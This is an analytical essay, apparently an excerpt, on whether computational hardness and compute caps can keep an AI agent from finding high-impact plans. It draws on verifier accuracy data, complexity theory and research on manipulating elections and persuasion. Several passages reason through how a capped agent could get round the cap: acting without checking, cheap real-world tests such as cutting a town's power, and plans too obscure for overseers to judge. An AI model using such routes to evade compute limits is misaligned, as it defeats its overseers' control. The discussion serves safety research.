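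A model can do the checking instead, but it makes more mistakes. Pandit and colleagues scored models by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on correct and on incorrect work, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The best checker, GPT-5, scored 89.7 per cent on whole solutions and 86.5 per cent on individual steps. The older GPT-4.1 scored 56.2 per cent on steps. That score and another in the paper imply that it accepted about 98 per cent of the correct steps but caught only about 14 per cent of the wrong ones. These models are from 2025. Newer ones may check better, but they also write solutions whose errors are harder to spot.

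Checking by a model is cheaper when the evidence is easy to look up. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, studied questions that take many web searches to answer. One asks for a video game from 1992 and gives clues about other games in the same series. Finding the game means searching through many candidates, while checking a proposed game means looking up each clue. The table gives the average number of tool calls, mostly web searches, that three models used to find an answer and to check one:

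| Model | BrowseComp (find / check) | BrowseComp-zh (find / check) | GAIA (find / check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 / 11.3 | 18.8 / 9.7 | 9.7 / 7.9 |
| K2 | 27.8 / 11.2 | 38.2 / 6.3 | 6.2 / 5.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 / 18.0 | 48.3 / 9.0 | 17.4 / 10.6 |

The gap is large on the two BrowseComp sets but almost disappears on GAIA, whose questions need fewer searches. If an agent checked every answer it found, checking would make up about a fifth of GLM-4.5's total cost on BrowseComp and almost half of K2's on GAIA.

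Zeng and colleagues also compared extra searching with extra checking. When GLM-4.5 made 8 attempts at each BrowseComp question, its most common answer was right for 35.7 per cent of the questions. Increasing the number of attempts to 32 took about 560 more tool calls and raised this to 40.8 per cent, although at least one attempt found the right answer for 67 per cent of the questions. Having the model check its original 8 answers instead took about 100 calls and raised accuracy from 35.7 to 45 per cent.

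These questions make checking easier because their answers already exist and every clue is on the web. An agent cannot look up whether an untried plan would work.

### Wentworth and Christiano on checking and generating

NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check. The conjecture that P ≠ NP therefore implies only that, when checking is easy, finding a solution can be harder. Wentworth raises this objection because many people take the conjecture as evidence that checking is easier than generating in general.

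He also gives an example in which checking is harder than finding. A program halts if it eventually stops running. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replies that this compares an easy case of generating with the hardest cases of checking. Someone who must build a pile of sand more than six inches high can make it twelve inches high, so that nobody needs precise instruments to check it. Someone who receives a program too obscure to check can ask for a clearer one. He thinks checking takes less effort than generating in most work people care about, such as reviewing papers and detecting fraud. Wei similarly says that a team needs years to build a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works.

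Wentworth answers that such checks are easy only because they are allowed to miss things. A reviewer does not have to find every error in a paper, and a visitor can see that a website works without being able to tell whether it is secure. Confirming that code is secure requires ruling out every possible attack. Christiano counters that once someone has pointed out a flaw, confirming it is usually easy.

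In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth extends the argument to ordinary goods. He thinks most things in his house have flaws he did not notice when he bought them and would have paid to avoid. He could not write down a test for which refrigerator best serves his long-term values. A commenter objects that this is no longer a computational problem, because nobody can describe a procedure, however slow, for solving it.

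Most of this dispute is about whether people can safely delegate work to AI systems, which requires checking work they did not do. An agent searching for a plan is in an easier position. It can stick to kinds of plan it understands and discard any it finds hard to judge. Another commenter on Wentworth's essay makes this point about generating in general. The agent may also have a simpler test than the buyer of a refrigerator. It is easy to observe whether a million people have lost power, though predicting it may be hard.

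Christiano's view therefore fits the agent's own search better, while the difficulties Wentworth describes mainly affect the people who oversee the agent. Avoiding obscure plans may still make the agent's search harder. If most high-impact plans are obscure, the plans it is willing to consider will have a lower hit rate.

### Repeated sampling with an imperfect checker

When an agent checks its own plans, no opponent is trying to deceive it, but a long search can have much the same effect, because each additional plan it checks is another chance for a bad one to pass the check.

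Iyengar gives an exact formula for this. Suppose the checker accepts a good plan with probability *τ* and a bad one with probability *f*. At a hit rate of *p*, it accepts any one plan with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. An agent that makes *N* independent tries and picks at random among the accepted plans ends up with a good one with probability

$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The expression in the large brackets is the chance that the checker accepts at least one plan, and it approaches one as *N* grows. The fraction in front is the share of accepted plans that are good. The agent's chance of success cannot exceed this fraction, however many plans it tries.

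For rare plans, this ceiling can be very low. Take the earlier hit rate of one in a billion and a checker that accepts every good plan:

| Chance of accepting a bad plan, *f* | Share of accepted plans that are good |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in a trillion | 99.9% |

If only one plan in a billion is good, the agent's checker must wrongly accept no more than about one bad plan in a billion for even half of the accepted plans to be good. None of the error rates measured above comes close to being that low.

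Repeated checks would solve the problem if their errors were independent. Five independent checks that each accept 1 per cent of bad plans would together let through one in ten billion. In practice, AI judges often accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that at least six of eight AI judges accepted about a third of them. Taking a majority vote of nine judgments instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent. On a set of science questions, fewer judges accepted the wrong answers, and using nine judgments improved the final success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

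Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed in 2024 that wrong programs that pass their tests limit what resampling can achieve, and that the best number of attempts is often small. Iyengar gives an example from mathematics in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sampled thousands of times per problem, produced at least one right answer for 98 per cent of the problems, but majority voting picked the right answer for only about 43 per cent.

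Further search can even make the result worse. Reddy M and Karmakar had a computer search for short programs that turned given inputs into given outputs. They compared a checker that ran each program with one trained to predict quality from superficial features. With one sample, the average true score was 0.079 out of 1. Running 2,048 samples and choosing the best raised it to 0.83. Using the trained checker's scores to choose, the true score peaked at about 512 samples and fell to 0.10 by 2,048, although the checker's scores kept rising. With a larger set of possible programs, the true score under the trained checker levelled off instead of falling.

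Reddy M and Karmakar also estimate how many extra samples a poor checker needs. If its scores have a correlation of *ρ* with true quality, and both follow bell curves, it needs about $N^{1/\rho^2}$ samples to match a perfect checker's result from *N* samples when *N* is very large. At a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 65,536 samples to match a perfect checker's 16. They warn that the formula greatly overstates the number needed when *N* is small, and an exact calculation for this example gives about 3,000. In their experiments outside the bell-curve model, the correlation did not reliably predict how many extra samples were needed.

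### Trials in the world and the limits of prediction

An agent can test a plan in the world without a model of how the world works, but it has to wait for the plan's effects to appear. If each trial takes a month and the agent runs one at a time, it can run twelve in a year, however fast its computer is. If one plan in a thousand works, it has a 1.2 per cent chance of finding one in that year. Running many trials at once saves time but makes them easier to notice.

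A failed trial may also reveal little about what went wrong. Wentworth describes a product that works only if all 100 workers have made their parts correctly. If the launch fails, each worker learns that something was wrong but not whether their own part was to blame, and finding out would be an expensive project in itself.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), argue that long-range plans are especially hard to check in advance. The further ahead an agent predicts, the more uncertainty there is that skill can't remove. Heavy computation improves weather forecasts for days to weeks ahead, but beyond that it does little better than simple rules. They expect the same for companies and countries, where many people react to one another. On this view, an AI engineer would have a large advantage over a human one, but an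 AI chief executive would have little advantage over a human executive with good AI advisers.

Their evidence is the scores of Swedish men on cognitive tests for military service. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, though the executives earned three times as much. This is weak evidence, since companies choose executives for many reasons, and differences among people may be a poor guide to the much larger differences between people and machines.

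Barak and Edelman also note that a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but an agent in the real world cannot. If each step of a plan may lead to a dead end, the share of attempts that yield any useful feedback falls exponentially with the plan's length. With a 10 per cent chance of a dead end at each step, only about one attempt in 200 gets through fifty steps.

One reader of the essay objected that an AI system needs to find only one long plan that works. Another objection is that the agent doesn't have to choose the whole plan in advance, because it can take a short step, see what happened and then choose the next one. In the sand castle example, digging twice and then building succeeds 43.75 per cent of the time, but an agent that looks at the result and keeps trying until the castle stands will eventually succeed.

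Going step by step saves most of the tries, as with the clicking lock, and it helps even when some failures are final. Suppose a plan has ten steps and each attempt at a step works half the time, but one attempt in twenty ends the project. An agent that commits to all ten steps in advance succeeds about once in a thousand tries, while one that can repeat failed steps succeeds about 39 per cent of the time. Unpredictability therefore limits plans fixed in advance much more than it limits an agent that can correct itself, if feedback comes quickly and most failures can be repaired.

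If Barak and Edelman are right, compute caps also limit long-term planning less than short-term planning. When extra computation does not improve a ten-year plan, removing it does not make the plan much worse.

### Acting without checking

A limit on computation restricts an agent more when the agent won't act on a plan without checking it and each check takes a lot of computation. With a limit of a million units of computation, an agent that uses one unit to write a plan and 99 to check it can examine 10,000 plans. If each plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of being high-impact, the agent's chance of finding a high-impact plan is at most 0.001 per cent.

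But the agent can also skip the checks, write a million plans and carry out every one, without identifying which will work. Its chance of at least one high-impact action is then about 0.1 per cent, a hundred times higher. It can't carry out a million plans that require factories or armies, but if each plan consists of sending a message, carrying out a million may take very few resources.

Skipping checks can help even an agent with a single try. Iyengar reports that a software agent solved 32.5 per cent of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each. When a model checked each answer and discarded those it rated as probably wrong, the figure fell to 25.1 per cent, because the checker discarded correct answers and the agent could not try again.

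The computation needed to check a plan therefore gives extra protection only if the agent's goal gives it a reason to check. An agent that would lose something by failing, such as money or its operators' trust, has such a reason. An agent that cares only about causing some large effect may not. A cap is supposed to work whatever the agent's goal, so whoever sets it should assume that checking takes no computation.

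Tests weaken the protection further, because they also affect the world. An agent that tests a blackout plan on a small town has already cut off the town's power. If it runs a thousand such tests and each leaves a thousand people without power for a day, a million people have lost power, even if every plan fell short of its target. The tests also take little computation, since the agent only has to choose what to try and observe the result.

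## What has been proved hard about planning

Premise 3 of the hardness argument is that no method finds high-impact plans with little computation in the cases that arise. Since the 1980s computer scientists have proved that several kinds of planning are at least as hard as every problem in NP. These proofs may not support the premise, because they concern extremely long plans, the best possible plan or the worst possible case, and an agent may not have to deal with any of these.

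### A planning problem with three blocks

A planning problem consists of facts that can be true or false, a starting state, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where the goal holds. Researchers call this format STRIPS, after a planning program from 1971.

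*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) gives an example with three blocks. Block C stands on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing stands on it. The preconditions for moving C from A to the table are that C is on A and nothing is on C. Afterwards C is on the table and nothing is on A.

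The solution takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. An agent that starts by putting B on C achieves half the goal, but A is then at the bottom of a stack of three, and the agent has to take the stack apart. Bylander's encoding uses 12 facts and 18 actions for this puzzle. For *b* blocks it uses $b^2+b$ facts and $b^3-b^2$ actions, so a hundred blocks need 10,100 facts and 990,000 actions.

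### Bylander's theorem and very long plans

Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a computer can test every possible certificate in turn and reuse the same memory for each. A polynomial-time algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem would yield one for every problem in PSPACE. Most theorists think no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

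The proof turns a computer into a planning problem. Facts record the contents of each memory cell, and three actions represent each step of the computation. The goal is for the computer to answer "yes", so a plan exists exactly when it eventually does. A fast method for solving every planning problem would therefore predict the result of any computation that fits in a modest memory, even one that runs for exponentially many steps. The theorem holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. Later work proved the same result for two preconditions and one effect, as Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) recount in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$^1_1$*.

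A computation that runs for so long corresponds to a very long plan. With *n* facts there are $2^n$ states, and a shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so it has at most $2^n-1$ steps. Some problems require that many. For example, suppose an agent has to turn on all 50 switches in a row, starting with all of them off. It can turn on a switch only if every switch to its right is already on, and doing so turns those switches off. Each step then adds one to the binary number that the switches represent, so the shortest plan has $2^{50}-1$ steps. At one step per second, it would take about 36 million years.

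This puzzle requires no search, because in every state there is only one switch the agent can turn on. The only difficulty is the length of the plan, and even an agent that had the plan could not finish carrying it out.

### Short plans

Planning is in NP when actions have certain effects and the number of steps in a plan is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. The plan itself is the certificate. A checker can follow it step by step in polynomial time, confirming that each action's preconditions hold and that the last state meets the goal.

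Bylander describes a case in which no plan needs to be long. If actions can make facts true but never false, each useful action adds at least one true fact, so no plan needs more steps than there are facts. Planning is still NP-complete under this restriction, because it can express 3-SAT. The agent permanently sets each variable to true or false, and the goal is to satisfy every clause in the formula.

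Bäckström and Jonsson (2011), in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*, separate the difficulty caused by long plans from other causes of difficulty. They write the permitted number of steps as a string of that many ones, so a problem that allows a million steps takes at least a million symbols to state. Because running time is measured relative to the length of this input, a long plan no longer makes a problem count as hard. By this measure, planning is NP-complete if a single step can be checked in polynomial time. They add that most of the standard test problems for planning programs are NP-complete or easier.

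An agent can carry out only plans that are short in this sense. So if the agent knows how its world behaves, these theorems support premise 3 no better than P ≠ NP does. Like P ≠ NP, they concern only the worst case.

### Planning with partial information

An agent often cannot see the whole state of the world or be sure what its actions will do. A *Markov decision process* is a planning problem in which each action leads to a random next state, with known probabilities, and the agent collects rewards. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, studied how hard it is to find the best policy. If the agent always sees the current state, a computer can find the best policy for a fixed number of steps in polynomial time by working backwards from the last step. If the agent sees only part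 of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

Here the plans are short, and the difficulty comes from the number of things the agent might observe. For example, a doctor who does not know which disease a patient has might get one positive or negative test result at each of 30 visits. The best treatment at each visit may depend on all the earlier results, and there are $2^{30}$, or about a billion, possible sequences of results. Only one will occur, but to choose the best first treatment the doctor has to consider how she would respond to each.

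*The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* covers agents whose policies must be small. Calculating the expected reward of such a policy is PP-complete, as it is for the compact plans that Littman and colleagues studied. Finding the best small policy is complete for NP$^{\text{PP}}$, a class like NP except that checking a certificate may involve solving PP problems.

### The best plan and a good enough plan

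These results on partial information concern the *best* policy. Finding one that is merely good enough may be much easier. With the blocks, for example, finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, as Bylander reports from earlier work, but an agent can always put all the blocks on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. If it leaves alone any block that is already in its final position with everything beneath it in place, this plan is at most twice as long as the shortest, because it moves every other block at most twice and any plan has to move each of those blocks at least once.

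The travelling salesman problem is a similar example at a much larger scale. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible one.

Some problems remain hard even when a solution only has to reach a threshold rather than be the best possible. Theorists usually prove that finding an optimum is hard by proving that some thresholds are hard to reach. If a computer could quickly determine whether any given threshold was reachable, it could find the best value by testing thresholds and narrowing the range.

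In 3-SAT, satisfying a larger share of the conditions becomes much harder above 87.5 per cent. If each condition involves three different variables, setting the variables by coin toss violates a given condition one time in eight, so it satisfies 87.5 per cent of them on average. Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed share above this, such as 88 per cent, is as hard as solving the problem completely, even when all the conditions can be satisfied together. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do it.

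A compute cap has to stop an agent from finding any plan whose effect exceeds the chosen threshold, which may be far below the largest possible effect. A proof that the plan with the largest effect is hard to find would therefore not show that a cap works. Supporting premise 3 requires evidence that every plan above the threshold is hard to find, and none of these theorems provides it.

### The claim that hardness limits AI

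Writers who use complexity theory to argue that AI will stay limited rarely make this distinction. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an essay from about 2014, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam argues that AI systems will not rapidly improve themselves because the difficulty of interesting problems grows much faster than their size. His main example is computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but exact calculations are still infeasible for systems of more than a few electrons.

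Naam then supposes that the effort needed to design an intelligence is proportional to the square of its level. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor about 40 per cent more intelligent than itself, and that successor could design one about 19 per cent more intelligent than itself. Each factor of improvement is the square root of the one before, so the factors are $2^{1/2}$, $2^{1/4}$, $2^{1/8}$ and so on. Their product approaches 2, so self-improvement would at most double the first AI's intelligence.

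Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, replies that the question resembles the Drake equation for the number of alien civilisations, a chain of probabilities that nobody knows precisely enough. Some of Naam's examples have also become weaker. He listed protein folding among the problems that decades of faster computers had not solved, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since learned to predict the shapes of many proteins without simulating their atoms exactly.

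Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues more broadly that computational hardness applies to every solver, however clever, whereas nobody can derive limits from the word "intelligence" because it has no technical definition. He expects hard problems to arise often enough in ordinary tasks to constrain AI systems, just as they constrain people, and he opposes drastic restrictions on AI research. His firm, Pebblebed, invests in technology companies.

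Adams's three examples are finding the shortest route through a list of cities, satisfying a logical formula, and packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. All three are NP-complete in their yes-or-no form, but computers solve many large instances of each. Known algorithms can also find, in polynomial time, a way to pack the bag with at least 99 per cent of the best possible value. Adams gives no example of a powerful plan that would require an exact solution to a hard instance, and he says he has no worked-out way to turn the guarantees of cryptography into guarantees about AI.

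### Gwern's objections and a fixed budget

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen reconstructs the general argument as a chain of premises: most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or harder; such tasks can be solved only when they are small, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals; solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly larger rewards; and these rewards have only small consequences in the long run. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but considers each premise doubtful or false.

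His objections were meant for agents that can acquire more computing power. Most of them apply equally to an agent with a fixed budget:

| Objection | Example | Does it help an agent with a fixed budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cases are easier than the worst case | The sorting method quicksort is usually fast but has a slow worst case | Yes |
| An approximate answer is enough | The tour of 1.9 million cities | Yes |
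| Randomised methods can be faster | An algorithm that sometimes fails but can run again | Yes, but each run uses part of the budget |
| Problems have special structure | Sorting numbers without comparing them with one another | Yes |
| The agent can change the problem | Lines on a warehouse floor that guide robots | Yes, if it can alter its surroundings |
| Implementations differ in speed | Better code or specialised chips | Only if they save operations |
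| The agent can get more computers | A company with millions of processor cores | No |
| Small advantages bring large rewards | Winning almost every chess match | Only if it has an advantage |

Under a cap that counts operations, an agent can do more with code that reaches the answer in fewer operations. Faster chips do not help, because a calculation uses the same number of operations on any chip.

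An agent may save the most computation by changing the problem. Gwern cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones. For example, an agent that cannot predict how a rival company will respond to its plan may be able to buy the company instead, which takes money or influence rather than computation.

Gwern shows how small advantages add up by comparing the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Their ratings imply that Komodo would score about 94 per cent in a single game but win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. This effect could help or hurt a capped agent. If its rivals have more computing power and play slightly better, it would lose nearly every match by the same arithmetic.

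Gwern points out that Naam's argument, especially in a second essay, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, assumes fixed resources. The models in that essay leave out new hardware, so each unit of computation adds less intelligence than the last. Gwern thinks this assumption is relevant to only a few scenarios, such as an AI confined permanently to one computer, and he doubts that a very intelligent system would stay confined. But a compute cap is meant to create this situation, so his objection applies to the hardness argument only if the agent can evade the cap.

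Even if the assumption holds, a fixed budget limits planning on hard problems less than one might expect. If finding a plan with *n* parts takes $2^n$ steps, a trillion steps are enough for 39 parts and a billion are enough for 29, so cutting the budget by a factor of a thousand lowers the limit by only ten parts. If the search took $n^2$ steps, the same cut would lower the limit from a million parts to about 32,000. Either way, the budget prevents high-impact actions only if every high-impact plan has more parts than the budget allows, and nobody knows how many parts the simplest one has.

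Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, argues that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better imperfect heuristics than people have, not the ability to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time. A reader of *10 quick takes about AGI* suggests that combinatorial explosion may limit intelligence, and the author replies that engineers design engines and computer processors even though trying out designs one by one would take far too long.

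### How planning programs solve large problems

Planning programs find many long plans without trying every combination of actions. One common heuristic estimates a state's distance to the goal by solving a simpler version of the problem, in which actions can make facts true but never make them false. If the preconditions require only that certain facts be true, the planner can find a plan for this simpler problem in polynomial time. Finding the shortest such plan is NP-hard, so the planner uses a reasonably short one and takes the number of actions in it as the estimate.

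In the three-block puzzle, the agent has three possible first moves. The simplified problem takes two more actions after moving C to the table, and three after either of the other moves. A planner that chooses the lowest estimate therefore moves C to the table first, even though putting B on C would achieve half the goal immediately. It puts B on C second, again because that move has the lowest estimate, and the third move completes the tower. The estimate provides feedback on an unfinished plan, like the clicks of the lock with ten dials. It can also mislead, because it ignores what an action undoes, and the planner then has to back up and try something else.

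Another method rewrites the planning problem as a logical formula. The planner fixes a number of time steps, then creates one variable for each fact at each point in time and one for each action at each step. The formula requires that an action's preconditions hold before it and its effects after it, and that no fact changes without an action. A program called a SAT solver then searches for values of the variables that satisfy the formula. If there are none, the planner allows more steps and tries again. For the three-block puzzle with three steps, the formula has 12 × 4 + 18 × 3 = 102 variables.

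Jussi Rintanen reported results for much larger formulas in *Planning as Satisfiability: Heuristics* (2012), which *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes. Both of these examples come from standard test sets, one about airport ground traffic and the other about satellite observations:

| Problem | Actions | Facts or other state variables | Time steps in the plan | Variables in the formula | Conditions in the formula |
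|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, instance 49 | 13,840 | 14,770 | 85 | 1.46 million | 141.5 million |
| Satellite, instance 33 | 989,250 | 5,185 | 20 | 19.89 million | 70.0 million |

The number of possible settings of the satellite formula's variables has about six million digits. Rintanen's planner found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to write out the formula, and never had to undo a choice. That is perhaps 50 billion operations on one processor core. A language model with 100 billion parameters uses about four times as many to produce one word or part of a word. A limit on computation that lets such a model write one sentence would therefore also allow this search.

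Rintanen's planner did not have to find the shortest plan. For the airport problem, it found a plan with 85 time steps and proved that none fits into 65, so a shorter plan may exist. The International Planning Competition has separate tracks for planners that must find an optimal plan and planners that may return any plan.

Some very small planning problems are still hard. Edelkamp and colleagues studied actions with only one precondition and one effect, and asked how long the shortest plan can be for a given number of facts. With five facts, a SAT solver proved that the maximum is 29 actions. With six, it found a problem whose shortest plan has 39 actions, and took about two weeks on one processor core to prove that this is the maximum. With seven, it found one with 50 actions but could not prove that this was the maximum. Six facts allow 120 possible actions and about $10^{36}$ sets of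 them. A proof of the maximum has to cover every set, whereas showing that the maximum is above a chosen threshold takes only one example.

Bylander notes that NP-complete problems appear to be hard only in narrow ranges and reports that most STRIPS problems are easy under certain assumptions about their distribution. The hardest instances of 3-SAT with randomly chosen conditions have about 4.3 conditions per variable. Almost any instance with far fewer conditions has many solutions, and a solver can prove relatively quickly that an instance with far more has none. Planning problems can also encode the search for a cryptographic key, and known planners fail on these problems when the key is long enough.

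Planners that solve standard test problems may not be able to find high-impact plans, because people have already written down every relevant fact and action in the test problems. Nobody has a comparable list for starting an epidemic or causing a bank run. An agent would have to work out the possible actions and their effects before a planner could search through them, and this may take much more computation than the search.

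## Where computational hardness has been relied on as a barrier: elections, persuasion and cryptography

Proofs that a problem is hard in the worst case don't show whether computational hardness stops anyone in practice. Researchers have expected it to in three areas. Theorists proposed it as a protection against dishonest voting, a Harvard researcher used it to explain why persuasion takes so much skilled work, and most secure communication on the internet depends on it. It has proved a weak barrier in elections and a strong one in cryptography, and there is little evidence that it is a barrier to persuasion.

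### Voting rules that are hard to manipulate

A voter manipulates an election by submitting a ballot that differs from their real preferences to get a better result. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that every voting rule sometimes allows this if at least three candidates can win and no single voter decides the outcome. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989), John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that under the right rule, even when a dishonest ballot would work, finding it could take more computation than the voter can do.

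Their example is a voting rule called second-order Copeland. It compares the candidates in pairs, and whoever wins the most of these contests wins the election. If several candidates tie, the winner is the one whose defeated opponents won the most contests in total.

Suppose six people have already ranked candidates A, B, C and D:

| Number of ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | B, C, D, A |
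| 1 | B, D, A, C |
| 2 | D, A, B, C |

A beats B, B beats D and D beats A, each by four votes to two. A and B beat C easily, while C and D tie with three votes each. A seventh voter can therefore decide only the contest between C and D.

This voter's real ranking is A, B, D, C. If the voter votes honestly, D beats C, so A, B and D have two wins each. Each has beaten one opponent with two wins and one with none, so their tie-break scores are also equal, and the winner is chosen by lot. If the voter swaps C and D, C beats D and each finishes with one win. A and B still have two wins, but A's tie-break score is now 3 and B's is 2, so A wins outright.

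The voter can try all 24 possible ballots when there are four candidates, but twenty candidates allow about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ballots, and every swap changes the win counts of two candidates and the tie-break scores of everyone who has beaten them. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that deciding whether any ballot would elect a given candidate is NP-complete, even for a voter who knows all the other ballots. In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for the single transferable vote, which Ireland uses in parliamentary elections. This method repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers that candidate's ballots to their next choices.

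Many common rules lack even this protection. Under the Borda count, which gives points for each position on a ballot, a voter can put their preferred candidate first and then fill each remaining place with any candidate who would still not overtake that one. The 1989 paper proves that this procedure finds a successful ballot whenever one exists. It also says that good heuristics might exist for the hard rules, which would make computational hardness less useful as a barrier in practice.

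### Manipulating typical elections

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm described such a heuristic in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate* (2006). It first counts the election with an arbitrary ballot for the manipulators to find an initial winner. Then, for each other candidate, it counts again with that candidate at the top of the ballot and the initial winner at the bottom. With twenty candidates this takes at most twenty counts. They proved that the heuristic finds every result the manipulators can bring about if two conditions hold. The first is that there are exactly two candidates the manipulators can make win. The second is that if they can make a candidate win, moving that candidate to the top of the ballot and the rival to the bottom never leaves the rival winning. In their simulations of common voting rules, a large share of the elections that could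 be manipulated met both conditions.

In 2008, Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan proved a theorem about how often voters can manipulate an election. It assumes three candidates, a rule that treats them alike, and *n* voters who each rank the candidates at random. Unless the rule is close to letting one voter decide, a randomly chosen voter who submits a random ballot has a probability at least of the order of 1/*n* of getting a better result than an honest ballot would give. The theorem does not address computational hardness, since a voter ranking three candidates has only six ballots to try. Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel later extended it to more candidates, with a lower bound on the probability that shrinks polynomially as the numbers of voters and candidates grow.

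In a 2010 study, Toby Walsh tested one of the hard rules, the single transferable vote. Using both random votes and votes from real elections, his program searched for a ballot with which one voter could change the result. In almost every case it easily found such a ballot or proved that there was none. An algorithm by Conitzer, Sandholm and Jérôme Lang can keep this search short. It follows the count round by round and branches only where the ballot could change which candidate is eliminated, so the work for *m* candidates grows roughly as $1.62^m$. For twenty candidates that is about 15,500, a tiny fraction of the number of possible ballots.

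Walsh's 2009 study examined how often elections are hard to manipulate under the veto rule, in which each voter votes against one candidate and the candidate with the fewest votes against wins. Votes can be weighted, as shareholders' votes are. With three candidates, A, B and C, a group that wants A to win has to divide its votes between B and C so that both lose to A. If the group has barely enough votes, it has to solve a form of the subset sum problem. If it has plenty to spare, almost any even split works, and if it has far too few, none does. When votes were random and independent, Walsh found that close cases were rare, even for groups with about a 50% chance of success. He could produce hard cases by making the other votes strongly correlated and the election exactly balanced, but adding one uncorrelated voter made them easy again.

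A group manipulating an election can also avoid a hard calculation by being slightly larger than necessary. Finding the best ballots for two people manipulating a Borda election together is NP-hard. But Michael Zuckerman, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proved that a simple greedy method needs at most one more manipulator than the minimum.

Piotr Faliszewski and Procaccia reviewed two decades of this work in *AI's War on Manipulation: Are We Winning?* (2010), covering both the hardness proofs and the results that undercut them. One such result is that in large random electorates, a group much smaller than the square root of the number of voters can hardly ever change the outcome, while a much larger one almost always can. For a million voters the dividing line is around a thousand, and it is nearly always obvious whether a group well above or below that size can change the outcome.

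Much of this evidence assumes random votes and manipulators who know how everyone else will vote. Real voters rarely know that, but this is a lack of information rather than computing power. Someone who wants to swing a real election also doesn't need to work out a strategic ballot, because they can try to change other people's votes.

### Choosing which facts to disclose

*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats persuasion as a search problem. A sender knows some facts and wants a receiver to believe a claim. The receiver updates correctly on each fact but does not ask what the sender has left out. The problem is to decide whether some selection of the facts would raise the receiver's belief in the claim to a given threshold.

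For example, suppose a seller wants a buyer to be at least 60 per cent sure that a used car will last another year. The buyer considers ten scenarios equally likely, and the car lasts in scenarios 1 to 4. The service record rules out scenarios 2, 5, 6 and 7, the mileage rules out 1, 5 and 6, and a test drive rules out 1, 7 and 8. The seller has eight options:

| Facts disclosed | Scenarios left: car lasts | Scenarios left: car fails | Buyer's belief |
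|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Service record | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Mileage | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Test drive | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Service record, mileage | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Service record, test drive | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Mileage, test drive | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 50% |

The service record is the most persuasive single fact, but a seller who discloses it can never get the buyer above 50 per cent. The mileage and the test drive seem weaker individually, but disclosing them together succeeds. Wojtowicz expects the search for a persuasive selection to be hard because each new fact changes what the others imply. With *n* facts there are $2^n$ selections, though checking any one of them is quick. He concludes that the problem is NP-complete, and he thinks this helps explain why litigation and strategic communication employ so many skilled people.

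His proof was wrong. It translates another NP-complete problem, exact cover, into a persuasion problem. Exact cover asks whether some of the sets in a collection contain every element exactly once between them, so no two of the chosen sets may overlap. Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, points out that the translation guarantees only that no element belongs to *all* the chosen sets. For example, the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} together contain 1, 2 and 3, and no element is in all three sets, so the translated problem has a solution. But any two of them overlap, so there is no exact cover.

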